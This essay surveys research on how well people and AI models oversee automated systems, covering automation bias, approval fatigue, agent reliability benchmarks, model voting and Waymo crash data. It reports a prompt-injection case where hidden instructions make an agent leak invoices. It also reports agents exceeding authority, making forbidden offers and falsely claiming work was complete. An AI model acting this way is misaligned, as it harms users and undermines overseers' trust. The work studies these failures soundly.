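Teams seem to do better when people and AI handle different parts of a task. Experiments that divided the work this way showed larger gains over people alone than other experiments did, and better results relative to whichever of the two was stronger alone. This makes sense, because a person who does a separate part can't overturn the AI's correct answers. Vara's software divides mammograms similarly, clearing some and leaving the rest to radiologists. But the experiments differed in many other respects, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Tasks that divide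 neatly may also simply be easier for teams.

In one of the more encouraging experiments, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people question a language model before answering difficult questions. The teams beat both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have caused longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that the conversations did harm. The result is consistent with people answering from their own knowledge when they can and otherwise accepting the model's answer. A team that works this way can beat both of its members without anyone detecting a mistake by the model, but its advantage shrinks as models learn what only the people knew.

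### Better on average, worse when the automation fails

Average performance is a poor measure of reliability. Suppose 100 participants each judge 20 cases and nobody makes a disastrous error. By the rule of three, those 2,000 decisions show only that the rate of disasters is probably below 0.15%. A reviewer who lowers a team's average score by a few points might still be worth keeping if they prevent one disaster in 50,000 cases, but an experiment of this size could not detect that benefit. Conversely, automation can raise the average while making the worst errors more likely.

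In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment that produced this second pattern. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced what needed a response. It announced 88 of the 100 events correctly, missed six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. Skitka had told these students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

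Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events overall, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid. The aid is worth having if every event matters equally, but not if the six unannounced events are engine fires.

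The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it actually caught 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that telling people a system is unreliable may not stop them from relying on it.

Skitka also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs to test whether a second person would catch what the first missed. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals. One explanation is social loafing, which means putting in less effort when others share the job. Another is that the co-pilots were also solving arithmetic problems. Whatever the reason, two people who both wait for the same aid to alert them are not independent safeguards.

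*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, found a similar weakness in professionals. Moderately experienced radiologists rated 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. With wrong suggestions they did only slightly better than inexperienced readers and far worse than very experienced ones, so a few years of practice gave little protection. Inexperienced readers were the most easily swayed by suggestions that were too alarming. However, a rating counted as correct only if it was the exact category on a standard scale of suspicion, and an error of one category does not always change what happens to the patient.

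A radiologist who follows a wrong AI suggestion may have looked at the evidence and deferred to the AI, or may never have looked properly. Eye-tracking can help show which happened. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. At least part of the problem therefore arises before radiologists judge whether to trust the AI, and it resembles the students' failure to check their gauges.

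The degree of automation also matters. The "lumberjack effect" that the National Academies describe comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated the rank correlation between automation and performance, which is 1 if performance improved with every step up and −1 if it fell with every step.

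| As automation increased | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The harm seemed most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In radiology, this is roughly the difference between software that marks a suspicious region and software that drafts the report.

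These correlations indicate the direction of the effect but not its size, and several of the experiments found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces. They agree with Perrow that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would mean that a laboratory task is not just a smaller version of running a power plant. This is a reasonable objection to using the numbers in a risk calculation, but a weaker reason to ignore the direction, because the problem would go away only if complexity made recovery easier.

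In driving, the most familiar case of recovery, take-over time is the interval between a car's request for help and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 30 metres in each second of that interval. Average take-over time is a poor measure of safety, since the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. A fast response may also be a poor one, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the traffic.

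How ready drivers are depends on what they were doing beforehand. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more often once the automation was on. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. A carmaker therefore can't assume that the typical driver is attentive, and would have to test its own system with the activities its drivers actually take up.

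### Checking the work of AI agents

A person supervising an agent that books travel or edits files has to find its mistakes in a long record of what it did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve important actions.

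Excluding runs that ended in technical faults or ran out of time, the person and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong. They got five of ten recipe lists wrong, and ten of twelve calculations of whether an aquarium pass would save money. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

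In a later experiment with another twelve people, the researchers tested a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster (g = −0.65 for time), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display that the agent was right (g = 0.85). With so few participants, these estimates are rough. But many people who wrongly accepted an answer said they did so because the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a sensible plan is little evidence that the agent carried it out.

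Checking other sources does not necessarily solve this. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people searched the web to verify long answers written by GPT-4. Afterwards, they were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

People who approve actions one at a time can also miss an action that looks harmless but completes something forbidden. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only someone who knows where the file's contents came from can see the problem.

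Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Its exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
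| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging the same facts better may also have helped, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points included zero. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fullest displays.

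In the table, reviewers blocked 45% of unsafe requests and 8% of harmless ones with the short description, and 76% and 14% with the best display. By the break-even condition from the earlier calculations, review in both cases reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if more than about 16% of requests are unsafe, which would be an alarming rate for an agent. The case for review therefore depends on unsafe actions doing much more harm than needless refusals. They usually do, since a refusal may delay work by a few minutes, but nobody can recall a leaked invoice.

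Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants, including all seven that overreached. A third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing whether the assistant could take them, had to ask first or could never take them.

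The first group blocked 60% of the overreaching actions, the second 54%, and the third, which wrote its own rules, 40%. Participants in the third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risky choices, but the experiment did not test this.

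The comparison is limited because Yan recruited some extra participants for the rules group alone, so the assignment was not fully random, and because the difference from the second group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Overreach is also not always harmful. One of the seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and most people in every group approved it. In the questionnaire, participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so asking users whether they feel in control would not have revealed which design protected them least.

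### Approval fatigue

Coding agents may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This effect is plausible and familiar to many developers, but few experiments have measured it.

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. At some point in each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers who saw it early in a session refused about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more requests refused about 5% of the time.

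The fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from approval fatigue. But about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures. The testers may not have read the request, may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a codebase that wasn't theirs. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 requests may have included a larger share of people who clicked quickly from the start.

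Anthropic ran the same commands through its own automated check, which blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, which is less than half their overall refusal rate. A person reviewing whatever the check let through would therefore have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110. Because the check and the testers tended to miss the same commands in this test, multiplying their failure rates would understate how often both fail.

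Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that an automated check is better than constant approval requests but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads. The test commands were obviously dangerous, but an attacker would try to make dangerous commands look routine.

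Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably safe, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which is more telling because it shows they are clearly willing to refuse when they have something to judge. However, a plan also invites objections based on taste, unlike a single command.

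Much of the remaining evidence comes from people's own accounts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports of agents damaging files. Poor user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31 cases the permission request was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. The reports show how review fails but not how often, because people rarely write a report when nothing goes wrong. Switching off permission requests is also a different choice from reading them carelessly, even if tiredness causes both.

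Developers describe similar worries in interviews and surveys. Of 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that get through review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. The survey collected opinions and did not test whether milestone checks catch more bugs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that developers may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit or a need to keep work moving, as well as fatigue. One developer interviewed for the paper refused several requests, watched the agent try another route, and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit.

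As evidence, direct observation falls between experiments and self-reports. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), researchers watched 19 developers supervise agents on their own coding tasks. This setting is more realistic than a test environment, but the study had no comparison group. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on. That sample is too small to show how common such a decline is, though it does show that it happens.

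Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on this literature in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* to extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They contend that long use of agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them. The experiments show only that people supervise agents poorly within a single session, and Anthropic's figures suggest that they get worse as it continues. None of the experiments followed the same supervisors for months, so they can't show a lasting loss of ability.

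Yan's results also count against the simplest version of the fatigue theory. The group that answered the most requests, 18 per person, blocked the most overreach, while the group with its own rules answered about 11 per person and blocked the least. The sessions lasted two or three minutes, which is too short to exhaust anyone, so these results don't contradict the decline after 50 requests. But cutting the number of requests won't necessarily make people judge the remaining ones better.

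### Volunteers and trained crews

Few of the people in these experiments resemble the crew of an aircraft carrier. Skitka's students had two five-minute practice runs. Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media. None of them lost anything by making a mistake. In the two-person flying task, the partners had no shared routine. Trained crews know what normal operation looks like, have a professional duty to object, and expect to be held responsible for the result. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people hired through online task platforms benefited less from AI than other participants, which suggests that the choice of participants can affect the results.

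Professional skill does not remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied automation bias in professional pilots using airline-style scenarios, and Skitka reports that it persisted in two-pilot crews in a companion study. In Dratsch's experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms also swayed moderately experienced readers, though less than they swayed novices. The moderately experienced readers called a scan unremarkable in 14 of 30 readings with the AI, down from 18 without it.

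Laboratory experiments may even overestimate how well people supervise AI in one respect, because errors are far more common there than at work. Half of the requests in Hossain's experiment were unsafe, and seven of Yan's 18 actions overreached, so participants had frequent reminders that something might be wrong. Someone who supervises a system that makes one error in 10,000 cases may go months without such a reminder, and a long run of correct results gives them good reason to stop checking.

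## Tests of AI agents working without human help

People often miss the mistakes of the AI agents they supervise, so an organisation also needs to know how reliable the agents are by themselves. Most tests report only the share of tasks that an agent completes. Two agents can each complete 80% of tasks even though one always fails at the same fifth of them and the other may fail at any task. This difference matters a great deal when nobody is checking the agents' work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) developed measures of consistency and of other aspects of reliability that an average leaves out.

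### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries assess reliability. They found four recurring concerns and designed tests of each for AI agents.

| Dimension | Question | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Run every task five times |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Make tools fail, change data formats, reword the instructions |
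| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Ask it after each task how confident it is |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Have an AI model look for violations and rate the harm |

The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each task had five rewordings of its instructions. In the runs with injected faults, the tools failed with a probability of 20%.

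The measure of whether results repeat is outcome consistency. If p is the share of an agent's runs at a task that succeed, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

and its overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has p = 0.8 and scores 0.6² = 0.36. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures. Rabanser and colleagues give credit for steady failure because an organisation can keep an agent away from tasks that it always gets wrong. The team's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, shows the odd result: the lowest-ranked agent completed only 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the top-ranked agent's 0.83. Five runs also flatter the agents a little. One with an exactly even chance of success would average 0.2, not 0.

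Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. For predictability, the penalty on each task is the squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that fails after stating 90% confidence loses 0.81 on that task, while one that fails after stating 30% loses 0.09.

The overall reliability score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because severe violations are rare, and a good score elsewhere could hide them in an average. Safety has its own formula:

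Safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that this OpenAI model broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where a minor violation is 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a serious one 1. Its safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96, which sounds better than breaking a rule in one task out of 16. The score is an average, so an agent that did something disastrous once in every 100 tasks and otherwise behaved perfectly would get 0.99. A company would have to look at the serious violations one by one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes keeping all such measures separate and setting minimum results before testing begins.

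### Two years of model releases

Overall reliability rose only slightly across models released over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Two OpenAI models illustrate the pattern on τ-bench. The older model's scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 60.3% | 79.5% |
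| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Predictability | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Tasks without a violation | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Most of the newer model's gain in reliability comes from predictability. Calibration improved noticeably across all 15 models, meaning that agents that reported 80% confidence came closer to succeeding 80% of the time. Recent models also generally broke fewer rules, although these two differed little. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

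An agent can be well calibrated without helping an organisation decide which cases to hand to a person. An agent that stated 70% confidence on every task and got 70% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help pick out the failures. Agents' ability to separate likely successes from likely failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

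Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Most agents handled tool failures well, but rewording a request could change the result.

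Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from the measures themselves. An agent that goes from never solving a task to always solving it gains nothing in outcome consistency, though its owner would call it more reliable. Most models also scored close to 1 for handling tool failures, which leaves little room to improve. The finding that agents still give different results on the same task is better supported than the nearly flat trend in the overall score.

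The study used only two benchmarks, ran the agents through only one program on each, and relied on an AI model to judge safety. The researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. The tests also had errors. The final results use only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 were faulty. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in a stored file or in copies on the web until the researchers blocked access to both. An early version of the consistency formula gave 0 to any task with mixed results.

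Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an organisation requires should rise with the agent's autonomy. Inconsistent code suggestions are only annoying if a programmer reviews them before use, but an agent that issues refunds by itself exposes customers to its inconsistency. An agent that fails unpredictably at 10% of tasks may therefore be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. It seems right that more autonomy calls for more reliability, but the argument assumes that the reviewer catches most errors. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so a company could not safely accept a much less reliable agent just because a person has to approve its actions.

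### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The dashboard includes no model newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Later studies mostly use two simpler measures. "Pass@k" is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k tries, and "pass^k" is the share it solves in all k. If every try has the same independent chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each independent try, it has a 99.97% chance of solving a task at least once in five tries and a 33% chance of solving it all five times. If the agent instead always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, both figures are 80%. The gap between them therefore shows how much an agent's results on the same task vary by chance from one try to the next.

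In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked whether each run had made the right changes to a simulated company database and no others. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and solved 47.5% of tasks in all 20 runs. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have solved almost none of them 20 times in a row, so it could do nearly half of the tasks quite dependably. The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs and solved 89% of tasks at least once, but only 11% in all 20 runs.

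The best choice of agent can depend on whether anyone checks the results. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of difficult programming work, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while a company that uses the first attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

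Retrying also requires noticing the failure, and agents often don't notice. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models in the coding tool Claude Code, in which three quarters of failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. In about 80% of failures on the business tasks, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes it carried on as if the step had worked. This seems to conflict with the good robustness scores at Princeton. The reason may be that an agent can get past a temporary fault by trying again, but has to rethink its plan when a refund is refused.

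*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest agents in these studies. Each agent spent simulated workdays in an office job, with other AI models playing its colleagues. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 84% of tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 50% in all three. The tasks are harder than typical office work because the researchers kept only those that at least one of four models had failed.

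In one of them, a television programming director has to move an advertiser's slot but must not offer a replacement until the sales manager agrees. GPT-6.2 Astra got everything right on one of its three workdays. On the other two, it offered replacement airtime without approval, and once it tried to withdraw the offer. This kind of failure was common. Across all the models, agents passed 93% of checks on technical work but 70% of those that depended on their relationship to other people, such as knowing who should make a decision.

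When the researchers let models reason for longer, failures to do something required fell by 30%, but cases of doing something forbidden fell by only 10%. A person who approves actions could in principle stop an unauthorised offer before it reaches the customer, but when an agent works alone, the mistake can only be addressed afterwards.

### Replacing the human check with other AI models

A company might have several AI models vote instead of having a person check their work. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from the software company Lyzr, proposes breaking a job into small steps and having five models do each one. A program groups answers that mean the same thing, and the largest group wins. If the vote is too close, more models join, up to 13 in total.

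If each of five models is wrong on 5% of steps and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 0.12% of steps, because at least three models must be wrong together. With 13 models, the rate falls to about one in a million. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million steps from trials on invoices, customer requests and contracts. That rate is the target of the "Six Sigma" method in manufacturing. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low through testing alone would take almost 900,000 steps without an error.

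The result depends heavily on independence. The paper also gives a limit on the error rate when errors are correlated:

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × (one model's error rate)

Patel and colleagues put the correlation ρ between models from different companies at about 0.08. At that value, the limit is about 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the reported figure. Their conclusion that the design could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 comes from an algebra mistake. Solved correctly, their formula guarantees the target only up to a correlation of about 0.00005, even with 13 voters. They acknowledge that voting cannot fix errors that all the models share.

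Different language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them. Buying a better model from a second supplier may therefore add less independence than the buyer expects.

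Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

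Adding more models with this correlation to the panel cannot raise the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. The correct answer here was whatever most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. The models were also older than today's best.

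Studies in other fields found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models from different developers predicted share price movements, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so three votes gave barely more information than one. Share prices are an extreme case because they are so hard to predict.

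Voting works better when a question has many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that on open-ended reasoning problems, wrong answers may scatter while correct ones agree, so the right answer can win even if fewer than half of the voters give it. Voting across repeated runs can also reduce errors caused by one agent's inconsistency. If an agent answers a question correctly in 80% of independent runs, a majority of five runs will be right 94% of the time. If it is right in only 20% of runs and its wrong answers agree, the majority will be wrong 94% of the time.

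An AI model can also check finished work, but its accuracy depends on its instructions. When Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, four of them objected to fewer than half of the failed runs. In 39% of the mistakes they let through, they described the forbidden act and approved of it. All 30 reviews of the two bad days in the television task ended in approval. But when a model had a written list of what the agent must and must not do, its verdict matched the human reviewers' verdict in about 95% of runs. AI can therefore take over much of the checking if people first work out what counts as a mistake.

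### When several agents share the work

Agents can divide a task instead of voting on it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a study by Cemri and colleagues, who examined more than 1,600 records of such systems at work and identified 14 kinds of failure in three classes. The examples below are invented and involve a group of agents that handles airline refunds.

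| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Vague instructions, unclear roles or missing limits | No agent has the job of checking whether a ticket is refundable |
| Misalignment between agents | Poor communication, conflicting aims or different versions of the facts | One agent cancels a flight that another has just rebooked |
| Verification | Weak or missing checks of the result | The checking agent confirms that a refund went out but not that the amount was right |

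Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough to prevent all of these failures, because even capable people fail in a badly structured organisation. This agrees with research on high-reliability organisations, though models have improved a great deal since the team collected its data. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* also cites research in which single agents with the same tools often matched or beat groups of agents at much lower cost, and a study in which debate between agents suppressed a correct minority view.

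Testing each agent separately will miss some of the problems that arise when agents interact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that interaction can make an agent's existing faults more or less frequent and can also create new ones. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost to a similar problem between components. When its legs deployed, they produced a false touchdown signal, and the software shut down the engines too early.

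Pan and colleagues describe two problems that come from how a group of agents is organized. In some hierarchies, agents exceeded their authority more often as instructions passed through more layers, even when they completed more of the work. A manager who watched only the completion rate would think the longer chain was better. Agents that run on the same model also tend to fail together.

Misunderstandings between agents might serve as an early warning. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies them partly so that engineers can detect trouble sooner. But its classification does not cover every problem in runs that ended well, and those runs would include near misses, in which agents misunderstand each other and still get the right answer.

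### Rare failures and real workplaces

Rabanser and colleagues ran each model five times on 26 airline tasks, for a total of 130 runs per model. If none of those runs contained a disaster, the rule of three would rule out only disaster rates above about 2.3%. Li and colleagues' business test has more than 10,000 runs per model, which would lower that limit to 0.03% if every run were a new case. At that rate, a company handling 10,000 requests a day could still have three disasters a day. However, the runs repeat the same 507 tasks. Repetition shows whether an agent is consistent, but not how it will handle a request the test doesn't include.

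The people in these tests are also easier to deal with than real ones. Li and colleagues' simulated customers cooperate and never change what they want. Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks. *CoworkerBench* is more like a workplace because colleagues can press the agent for favours or withhold information. But each test lasts one day, and the colleagues coordinate only through the agent or scripted events. In a real office, the sales manager might hear about the unapproved offer from someone else and ring the advertiser within minutes, or the whole team might gradually stop checking what the agent promises.

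It is also difficult to compare agents fairly with people. Barres and colleagues had professionals do some of the same workdays, many of them with an AI assistant. The average agent scored well above the professionals on technical checks, but only one percentage point higher on discretion and fairness, a difference that could be due to chance. The professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed, so they would probably do better in their own jobs.

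Engineers normally express reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure. Rabanser and colleagues accept that nobody can yet do this for AI agents, because an agent may meet almost any website, tool or instruction, and people do not always agree on what counts as a failure. GPT-5.5's overall reliability score of 0.89 on τ-bench is therefore not a probability, and an airline could not use it to predict how many wrong refunds to expect next month.

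## Operating records and clinical trials of deployed systems

Driverless taxis have a count of real failures over a known amount of work, which AI agents lack. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. A randomised trial has tested AI in breast screening with more than 100,000 women. However, nearly all of this kind of evidence compares an AI, or a team that includes one, with people working without AI. As with the experiments, very few studies compare a team with the AI alone.

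### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed study. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers sorted crashes into eleven types and estimated how many of each type human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven types was significantly more common than the estimate for human drivers.

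Other researchers can check the crash counts, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes and publishes the reports. The mileage comes from Waymo, and no national rule requires companies to publish their mileage. Waymo's competitors release little or none, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

Waymo updates the comparison on its safety page. These are the figures up to June 2026:

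| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Even with no deaths, its mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed.

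The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with a predicted 169. These crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To calculate the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers count the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates, and divide by the miles that such vehicles drove there. They leave out motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. They count vehicles rather than crashes because a collision between two ordinary cars involves two human drivers, while a Waymo crash usually involves one Waymo car. Counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

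The researchers then give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. Finally, they raise the benchmark for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of these are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The comparisons for airbag deployments and serious injuries do not use the correction, so it cannot explain Waymo's good results there.

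The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and exhausted drivers, so the comparison shows what happens when Waymo's cars replace average driving, but not whether they are safer than a careful, sober driver. Waymo's cars are newer than average, but that seems to explain little of the difference. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers in general, and 86% fewer than people driving 2018 to 2021 models.

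### An independent check

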